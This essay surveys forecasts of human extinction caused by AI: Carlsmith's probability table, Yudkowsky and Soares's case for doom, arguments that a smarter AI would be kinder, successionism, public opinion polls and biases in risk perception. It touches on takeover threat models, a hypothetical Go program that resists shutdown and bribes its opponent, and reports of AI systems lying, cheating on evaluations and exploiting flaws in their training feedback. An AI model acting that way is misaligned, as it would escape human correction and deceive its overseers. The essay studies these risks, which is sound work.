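Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they found that AI was currently unlikely to do so on its own, but that it could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he considered pandemics and nuclear war more real concerns than AI doom.

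Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI could take billions of years to kill everyone. This reasonably answers the objection that the last survivors would be hard to find, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain permanent control, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

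### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turns these considerations into a probability in six steps. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product.

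| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
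| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two 40% estimates show that he does not assume a competent machine will be badly directed or will win. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He also sees a very large gap between causing a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and defeating humanity. Serious incidents might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans.

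In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Treating the first two premises as settled and leaving the other four figures unchanged gives almost 10%. In autumn 2025, on leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it is not quite an update of the earlier forecast. Carlsmith said that writing out the most promising safety plan he knew had made him more pessimistic. The plan amounted to hoping that the problem turns out to be easy, or getting weaker AI systems to solve it quickly when people could not fully check or trust their work.

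Others who have used this approach get similar results. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports that he assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then decided that about 4% was better. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a different model and puts the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%, assuming developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. These forecasters belong to overlapping social circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily" selected for being worried about it.

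When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. That range is very wide, but ranking risks takes less precision than estimating them. Even 1% by 2070 is ten times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over a whole century. A sceptic could choose values below Carlsmith's lowest. His total also includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so it does not show that AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

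### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reach a much more extreme conclusion from similar premises in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their main claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

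Their first reason is that developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect AIs "that will not hate us" but will have alien preferences. Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes that phrase from their book. They also consider conflict almost inevitable, and think a superintelligence would win as easily as chess programs now beat the best human players.

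People who hold this view use the chess comparison to explain why they don't think they need to describe exactly how humanity would lose. An amateur can be sure of losing to a good program without predicting its moves. But chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board, whereas a new AI system would start on hardware that people own and could observe only part of the world. A large enough advantage in planning might make up for that, though the comparison does not show how large it would have to be.

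According to a critical review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a badly directed AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Carlsmith's 40% estimates correspond roughly to the first two questions, and the book's near-certainty requires both to be close to 100%. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but they question its evidence. They are not neutral, since they were replying to critics who say their work will destroy the world.

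### How much multiplied guesses are worth

Small errors compound when a forecaster multiplies guesses, as with the four routes to survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe. If each of six probabilities is a quarter too high, the product is almost four times too high. Estimates from people who do not show their steps differ even more widely. Axios reports figures for AI doom ranging from 10% to 20% (Hinton) up to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy).

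Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that estimates with many steps tend to come out too low. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky explains that Silver had probably not imagined how his own beliefs would change as Trump cleared each hurdle (also quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, 2016). A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he first appeared.

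The same could happen with AI. If systems in use had already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage, that would suggest that developers were bad at controlling them, and the next failure should seem more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities assume that the earlier premises are true, but he admits that such a world is hard to imagine properly. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also calls his result a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

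*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 40%, but if the true chance of each is 1%, the total is under 10%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so a long list of routes can make a high estimate seem better founded than it is.

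### The objection from history

A forecaster might instead ignore arguments about AI and count past disasters. Steinhardt, an AI researcher, listed 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. A stricter list, of events that killed at least 1% within a decade, contains five wars, eight famines and four epidemics. None of these events involved a machine escaping human control. Steinhardt concludes that, because many new technologies have appeared over the centuries, the arrival of another should not by itself move a forecast far from the historical rate.

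Steinhardt nevertheless thinks AI is an exception. The main killers on his lists are large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and adapt, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in larger groups than people can, and they may seek power. Few earlier technologies had even one of these traits. From the historical record, he estimates about a 5% chance over 25 years of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points.

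Steinhardt got the 5% by counting and added the 10 points on his own judgement, so the record supports the 5% much more strongly. A sceptic could say that anyone who looks for similarities between AI and past causes of mass death will find some. Steinhardt also mentions points in AI's favour, including that it might help prevent famines. But his method makes the disagreement more specific, because people who reject the extra 10 points can say which of the dangerous traits they think AI will lack, or why having them would not matter.

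History is a poor guide to which catastrophes are most likely to cause extinction. No event on the list killed everyone, and none could have, since people survived to compile it. The list also includes no war between countries with large nuclear arsenals, so anyone who strictly refused to fear unprecedented events would have to dismiss extinction by nuclear war as well as by AI. History does provide a better basis for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because wars are common and nuclear weapons make the worst of them deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts both nuclear weapons and AI among the new threats created by humans, for which humanity's long survival is little reassurance.

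## The view that a more capable machine would be kinder than people

Some people think rogue AI is unlikely because they expect machines to become far more capable than humans. They believe that a mind that reasoned better than any person would also understand better how to treat others, and would act on that understanding. Many add that humans have set a low standard for kindness. This view gives them less reason to fear machines as they improve, and more reason to fear what humans will do in the meantime.

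### From better reasoning to better conduct

The philosophical argument for benevolent AI needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. A better reasoner discovers more of these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral reason is motivated to act on it, and in a fully rational agent this motivation wins.
4. The moral truths favour keeping humanity alive and free.

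The third premise goes back to Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows the best course willingly takes a worse one, so wrongdoing is a kind of ignorance. Immanuel Kant thought morality binds every rational being, human or not. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Kant also held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and stronger motivation to act morally. If that is right, a superintelligence wouldn't need human biology or a human upbringing to see that it should not kill people.

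The second premise gets much of its appeal from a comparison with mathematics. People can't see or touch prime numbers, but they can discover facts about them by reasoning carefully. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know mathematics, and it might seem odd if it could find the truth in every abstract subject except ethics.

Moral realists also point out that some goals seem irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If this preference is irrational, as most people feel it is, then we can use reason to criticise goals as well as the plans for reaching them. A machine that cared only about paperclips might be making a similar mistake, which it might notice if it were intelligent enough.

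But Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label and that the pain will hurt just as much, so it is hard to see what he would learn by being more intelligent. A moral realist can still think that a brilliant mind might stay wrong about what matters.

### Education and moral progress

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a less abstract argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023 during a year he spent at OpenAI working to make the company's products safer. He accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, but rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant" version of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with widening empathy and helping to end slavery. If learning makes people better, he argues,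 intelligence and goals can't be unrelated in practice. He accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which leaves room for some connection between the two.

This is better evidence than Parfit's example because it concerns what minds actually do. However, nearly all human students start with some capacity for sympathy, which a machine might lack, and education may work by extending that sympathy to more people.

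Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis on the scale of a civilisation. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. That would show that morality attracts intelligence, but the argument about AI needs intelligence to produce morality. Many of the scientists he lists were Jewish and had reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their views on ethics. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which complicates the claim that it was the more moral one.

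Aaronson describes his reply as emotional. Fearing a mind because it is alien and very clever reminds him of school bullies and of regimes that persecuted intellectuals, and he has spent his life opposing both. His reply suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from how people feel about intelligence in general.

Aaronson has since become more worried. In a 2025 comment on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he said he still did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. But he noted that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, and he urged governments to be more cautious.

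### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk is invalid, without arguing that AI will be good. They say the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. It combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this claim is true of general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends and is the sense Bostrom had in mind.

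One argument rests on a comparison between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that thought like the soldier would stay within its task, as a chess program does. One that thought like the general might escape human control, but it could also reconsider its goals.

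Müller and Cannon's main example is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In a typical story of AI catastrophe, it works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why such a machine could not also realise that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They consider it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

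The line between the two sets is less arbitrary than they suggest. Thoughts about bribes and off switches are about how to win, so a planner trying to win has a reason to look for them and act on them. It may also understand that people find bribery dishonourable, since this would help it predict their behaviour. But it could know this as an atheist knows what a religion forbids, without feeling bound by it.

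Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and say that moral insight without moral motivation is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. It is fair to ask for that defence from anyone who thinks catastrophe is certain, but a forecaster needs only some probability that a machine would understand morality without caring about it. Müller and Cannon do not show that this is impossible. They acknowledge that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating. They also accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

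In an aside, they say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might conclude this. They don't advocate the position, and they add that such an outcome might not involve harming anyone. But the aside shows why the argument for benevolent AI needs its fourth premise. A machine that discovered the moral truth might decide it owed more to animals, or to other machines, than to people.

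### From facts to values

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A superintelligence might know every fact about pain, including how nerves carry it and what people will do to avoid it, but these facts would give it no reason to prevent pain unless it already cared about pain or accepted the principle that pain is bad.

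A follower of Kant can answer that the principle comes from reason and not from facts. This may be right, but philosophers still disagree about it after more than two centuries. Mathematicians can usually settle disagreements by checking a proof, but moral philosophers have no agreed equivalent. Careful reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may not have any contradictions to remove.

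### Why current models behave well

The behaviour of current AI models may seem to show that a more capable machine would be benevolent. Chatbots have recently become much more capable, and they are usually polite and helpful. When Thorstad described a murderous plan for curing cancer to GPT-4o, its reply rejected the plan. Aaronson notes that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being "friendly, helpful, and inoffensive".

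But developers deliberately train their models to behave this way while also making them more capable, so ability and conduct could have improved together even if neither caused the other. A better test would be to train systems just as capable as these towards harmful aims and see whether the more intelligent ones drifted back towards kindness. There is already some evidence that conduct doesn't improve automatically with ability. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them.

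Training might still make capable machines kind, even if moral realism is false. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people should treat each other, and developers can then reward them for acting accordingly. But the machines' kindness would depend on the skill and intentions of the people who trained them, so a careless developer could not count on a machine being kind just because it was intelligent.

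### Humans as the greater danger

The case for machines is easier to make if they only have to be better than people. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist who studies nuclear decision-making, and Adam Waytz, a management professor who has advised Google on its chatbot, make this comparison in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, a 2023 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They accept that AI could become an imminent danger, but they think human decision-making is a far bigger threat at present and that AI is the best tool for reducing it.

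Their most relevant evidence comes from war games involving weapons of mass destruction, in which senior leaders showed an alarming tendency to start catastrophic attacks. Cerf and Waytz write that AI made better decisions than people in nearly all the scenarios they explored, though the essay gives no figures. In most cases, people rejected the AI's choice at first but came to prefer it after more thought, so the standard of success was what people wanted on reflection. These results are a good reason to let leaders consult AI before they launch anything, but they are weak evidence of how a system with its own aims would behave.

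They also argue that algorithms are easier to correct than people. One algorithm for scoring patients' health risks underestimated the needs of Black patients because it measured illness by the cost of care, and American society spends less on their care. Once researchers found the problem, they could easily change the algorithm to give relatively unbiased scores, whereas people's prejudices are much harder to change. But a rogue AI would not have this advantage, because people could no longer correct it.

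Some of the essay's other comparisons are weak. Cerf and Waytz attribute 98% of American road accidents to human error, but humans do nearly all the driving, so the figure can't show which kind of driver is safer. The same problem affects any comparison of the harm people and machines have done so far, because governments have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 and no AI system has had comparable power to abuse.

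Cerf and Waytz are more convincing when they say that people should ask whether AI is better than humans at a task rather than whether it is perfect. This is a sensible standard for a medical scan or a self-driving car, where a mistake harms a limited number of people and someone can withdraw the system, but it is less adequate for a decision that nobody could reverse.

### Would people rather have AI in charge?

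In IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. More than half of the 2,500 adults surveyed worried that robots would replace jobs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), so evidently people can prefer AI to their politicians and still worry about it.

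Later polls gave very different results. The table includes IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) and a recent survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public opinion on how to govern AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | European adults | AI makes important decisions about running the country | 25% |
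| IE University, 2021 | Europeans | An algorithm takes some of the seats in parliament | 51% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely US voters under 40 | An advanced AI controls most public policy | 41% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | AI makes community decisions on people's behalf | 3.7% |

Much of this variation probably comes from the wording. The 2021 question described an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests", so respondents did not have to decide whether it would be benevolent. The question also proposed reducing the number of parliamentarians, but IE University announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace them "with robots". Support was 75% in China and 31% in Britain, while 60% of Americans were opposed. In the same survey, only 15% of Europeans would prefer a robot taxi driver to a human one for the ride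 home.

Rasmussen Reports, working with the advocacy site StoppingSocialism.com, introduced its question by saying that many Americans are unhappy with their officials. It also asked about putting an advanced AI in command of the world's largest armed forces, with the stated aim of reducing deaths in war. About 35% were in favour and 56% against. Those in favour come closest to the view that humans are the greater danger, though they had again been told that the machine would have a good purpose.

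Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project found that many more people trust AI's judgement than want it in charge. The project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on more than 6,000 people surveyed in 2025, reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, while 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds that year, though with about 1,000 people in each round, the rise could be chance.

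In the more recent survey, almost the same share, 36.6%, thought AI could decide better than their representatives. Yet when choosing how their community should make decisions, only 3.7% wanted AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted it to help them understand the issues before they decided for themselves. Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. One widely endorsed explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. The respondents were mostly under 35 and recruited online, so the exact percentages may not hold worldwide.

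Americans gave a similar answer about medicine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked them to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, and 81% wanted both AI and a human. People who refuse to put AI in charge may therefore not doubt its competence, and those who prefer it to politicians may just have a low opinion of politicians.

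### How much the belief lowers a risk estimate

Believing that machines would be benevolent lowers a person's estimate of the second of the four factors in the risk, the chance that a very capable system has harmful aims. In the illustrative table for those factors, a person who came to expect more competent machines raised their estimate of extinction by rogue AI from 0.32% to 3.8%. If they now consider the philosophical argument and give its four premises probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, they should think the whole argument has about a 30% chance of being sound.

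If a sound argument would rule out harmful aims, and an unsound one would leave the estimate unchanged, the chance of harmful aims falls from 20% to 14%. The risk of extinction falls from 3.8% to about 2.7%, which is still more than eight times the original figure. The person would need to be about 92% sure of the argument for their optimism about competence to lower their overall estimate. A moderately convincing case for benevolence therefore doesn't make greater competence reassuring.

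People who are nearly certain that a more capable machine would be kinder than humans will rank catastrophes differently. If someone puts extinction by nuclear war at 0.5%, lowering their estimate for rogue AI from 3.8% to 0.38% moves it from first to second, although their opinion of nuclear war has not changed. They might also lower the nuclear figure if they expected wise machines to advise governments. They would have a new reason to worry about human control of AI, because a machine that obeys its owner would be no better than its owner.

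Aaronson's figures roughly fit this pattern. In 2023 he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from causes such as nuclear war or runaway climate change, "way higher" than 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because many existential catastrophes would leave survivors. He also expects AI to be involved in some way in any catastrophe, because it will be involved in nearly everything.

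### People who would welcome a successor

Some people would be content for machines to take humanity's place. The best-known advocate of this view is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's most prestigious prize. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation can make humanity act on a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that the future belongs to AI or AI-enhanced people.

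Many people who fear rogue AI would accept every one of these steps but, unlike Sutton, would regret the result. Sutton considers the arrival of designed beings one of the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars and the origin of life. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, he recommends greeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he has also called for decentralised cooperation between people and AI, and said that public fear of AI comes partly from its politicisation.

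Sutton's optimism does not depend on the argument from moral truth. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He relies more on his low opinion of the present, saying that humanity "has not had a super good track record". Patel replied that Russians who wanted the tsar gone still had reason to ask what would replace him.

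Sutton also expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. If he is right, the good behaviour of today's language models is a poor guide to the behaviour of their successors, since they would learn less from human writing.

Others do expect machines to be morally better. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a meeting of "successionists", who believe that AI could become morally superior to us and that aligning it with human values is therefore wrong. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed with this view. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says that the few people who think humanity should get out of the way are very influential.

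*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about and it is a relief to believe that replacement by machines would be heroic or inevitable. This may be true of some successionists, but a comforting belief is not necessarily false.

People who would welcome AI as humanity's successor can be calm about it without thinking human extinction is unlikely. Landymore reports Sutton's view that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Succession need not kill anyone, so we can't tell from this remark how likely Sutton thinks extinction is. But if any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future counts as an existential catastrophe, he is predicting something very close to one. If a survey measured only his level of concern, he would be counted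 among the people who think the risk is low.

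## The view that fear of AI comes from ordinary biases

Some sceptics think the fear of rogue AI has more to do with human psychology than with machines. AI is new, seems hard to control and behaves a little like a mind, and decades of films have shown it turning on people. A person might therefore be afraid of it whether or not it was dangerous. Psychologists have studied such reactions to other technologies since the 1970s. Their work helps explain why AI makes people uneasy, but it is less useful for explaining why some people think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

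### Dread and unfamiliarity

Much of this research uses a method that the psychologist Paul Slovic made famous with *Perception of risk* (1987). Researchers give people a list of hazards, such as handguns, X-rays and nuclear power, and ask how risky each one is. They also ask people to rate each hazard on several scales, such as from voluntary to involuntary, or from killing one person at a time to killing many at once.

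Some scales measure nearly the same thing. If people mostly rate the same hazards as uncontrollable and as catastrophic, one score can replace both ratings. Early studies used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds such groups of scales, to reduce nine scales to two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that seem new, invisible or poorly understood, or whose effects are delayed. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, researchers have also repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

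*Rating the Risks*, an early study by Slovic's group, asked three groups of lay people and a group of experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of people each killed in a year, while the lay groups' judgements followed it only loosely. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the judgements of two of the lay groups almost perfectly. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was a disastrous one. A safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

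High dread scores for rogue AI would not show that people overrate its risk. Rogue AI is uncontrollable by definition, and extinction is as catastrophic as an event can be, so even a calm analyst would give it extreme scores on several of the dread scales, whatever its likelihood. To find a bias, researchers would have to show that dread pushes people's estimates above what the evidence supports. They could do this for motorcycles by counting deaths, but rogue AI has no death toll.

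Later research has also supported dread more than unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible risks, including AI. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80% of the variation in nine scales. Most of this came from the first, which resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought things were. The second did not match the old idea of unfamiliarity very well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* similarly reports that the nine measures did not always divide into dread and unfamiliarity for American attitudes to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them.

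### Where people place AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues applied the method to generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images) in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, 156 of them in information technology. Each worker rated seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and identity theft, from 1 to 7 for overall risk, and then on five scales for dread and four for unfamiliarity.

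Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Most of the others were high on dread but familiar. Yet the workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards, and rated malware and the theft of identities and passwords near the top of the scale. For every hazard, workers who felt more dread also saw more risk. Unfamiliarity was only weakly related to perceived risk, and for some hazards the relationship was not statistically significant.

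So people can find AI strange and still think it less dangerous than a stolen password. The study doesn't show what these workers thought about rogue AI, because the questionnaire described a tool for making content. Someone might use ChatGPT every day and still fear a superintelligence. But the study is evidence against the idea that AI seems very risky simply because it is new.

### Liking a technology and fearing it

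The more people like a technology, the more useful and safe they tend to think it is. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, a mental short cut in which one good or bad feeling influences both judgements. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit in research on subjects from gene technology to nuclear energy. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found the same relationship between the perceived social risk and social value of AI.

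Risk and benefit are different questions, since a drug can be both effective and dangerous, but people mix them up. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, gives the example of genetic modification. People who see no benefit in genetically modified food can easily imagine it producing monsters, while diabetics who rely on genetically modified insulin dismiss the danger.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 possible developments in AI over the next decade, from creating jobs to perceiving humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 chosen at random. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated the developments on average, and benefit had the greater weight. Perceived likelihood had no significant relation to how positively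 people rated a development. If disliking a possible future made it seem more likely, such a relation should have appeared. However, these are averages for each development, so they could hide a bias in some individuals.

The affect heuristic can also make people less afraid. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thinks the appeal of AI's benefits makes people reluctant to consider an AI takeover. If so, believing that machines are competent could lower someone's risk estimate even if they had never asked whether machines would be benevolent. They would like a competent machine because it seemed useful, and liking it would make it seem safe. The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and impartial than people, might strengthen this effect.

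Sandman also observes that hardly anyone in a dispute about risk argues that something is both very dangerous and very beneficial. Yet many people who worry about rogue AI think AI is both. Aaronson, for instance, thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in its extinction. The affect heuristic doesn't explain this combination of beliefs.

### Films and news

Availability means judging an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* has a vivid example of machines defeating humanity, although neither film is evidence that machines could do so. News may have a similar effect. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of three decades of *New York Times* articles, which found more positive than negative coverage of AI overall but growing concern about loss of control. Another study they cite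 found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT.

People's associations do seem to matter when they judge risks in general. Hussain and colleagues built a statistical model from free associations, the words people produce when they see a cue word. It accounted for about 75% of the variation in average risk ratings, compared with 82% for the nine traditional scales and 91% for a model that used both. But people may associate "war" with "death" because wars kill people, so associations can reflect accurate information as well as bias.

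Surveys that ask people to list causes of extinction without prompting come close to testing availability directly, and relatively few people name AI in them. Availability might explain why the share of Americans who mention AI has risen. But news coverage gives people real information as well as frightening images, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two. Films might even make the danger harder to take seriously, because people have mostly seen it in fiction.

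### Fear of strange minds

In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist argued in 2017 that people fear AI because their ancestors had good reason to fear strangers. Before there were courts and laws, an unfamiliar group might attack at any time, so natural selection favoured people who became wary at small signs of outsiders, such as tracks in the dirt. Signs of greater ability called for greater fear, so twenty people's tracks were more alarming than one person's, and a sophisticated weapon was more alarming than a fishing pole. A very intelligent machine might now trigger the same fear. The psychologist points out that people also imagine aliens and ghosts as hostile, although there is no obvious reason why dying would make a normal person a psychopath.

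Stories are weak evidence for this, since writers have an obvious reason to prefer hostile aliens to friendly ones. The ancestral rule was also sensible, because when you can't tell what a stranger wants, you can at least judge from their weapons how much harm they could do. Applying the same rule to a machine whose aims nobody can check isn't clearly a mistake.

The psychologist tries to reassure readers by pointing out that pandas and sloths are far more intelligent than wasps but much less aggressive, and that breeders made dogs both tamer and, in some ways, smarter. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings aggression, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose pi-calculating machine is dangerous without being aggressive. Bostrom would also accept that a brilliant machine could have as little ambition as a sloth, since that follows from the orthogonality thesis. He and the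 psychologist disagree about whether AI "will have whatever emotions we wish to give it". The agent that ignored its coin is evidence against the psychologist's view, since its researchers didn't intend that behavior.

Iris Berent, a professor of psychology at Northeastern University, gave a different explanation in 2020 in the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*. She argues that people understand objects and living agents differently. They would be astonished if a ball started rolling by itself, but not if a person got up from the couch, because they assume that a mind moves the person. Even people who know that the brain does the thinking feel, deep down, that mind and matter are separate. A thinking machine conflicts with this intuition. Rather than give it up, people credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own. This combination of mind and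 matter frightens them, and they mistake their own fear for a threat from the machine. Berent notes that long before computers existed, people told stories of creations that rebelled against their makers, such as Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic.

Berent cites extensive psychological testing for the claim that people separate mind from matter, but gives no comparable evidence that this makes them afraid of AI. Her own examples of thinking machines include the voice assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which people use without much alarm. If people fear AI as they once feared strangers, they should become more afraid as it becomes more capable, whereas if the mixture of mind and matter disturbs them, a fairly stupid robot could frighten them as well. Neither essay reports an experiment that would decide between these two explanations.

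Berent accepts that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She worries that improbable scenarios will distract people from present dangers. But DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, summarises three experiments with more than 10,000 people in which concern about present harms remained high even after dramatic warnings.

### People who gain from alarm

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks self-interest explains some of the alarm. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to regulate competitors heavily, including those that release their models openly. He says some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others want attention, or hope to sell services that help companies comply with new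 rules. Ng adds that some people become alarmist gradually. They receive praise for a mild warning, give a stronger one, and then feel obliged to remain consistent.

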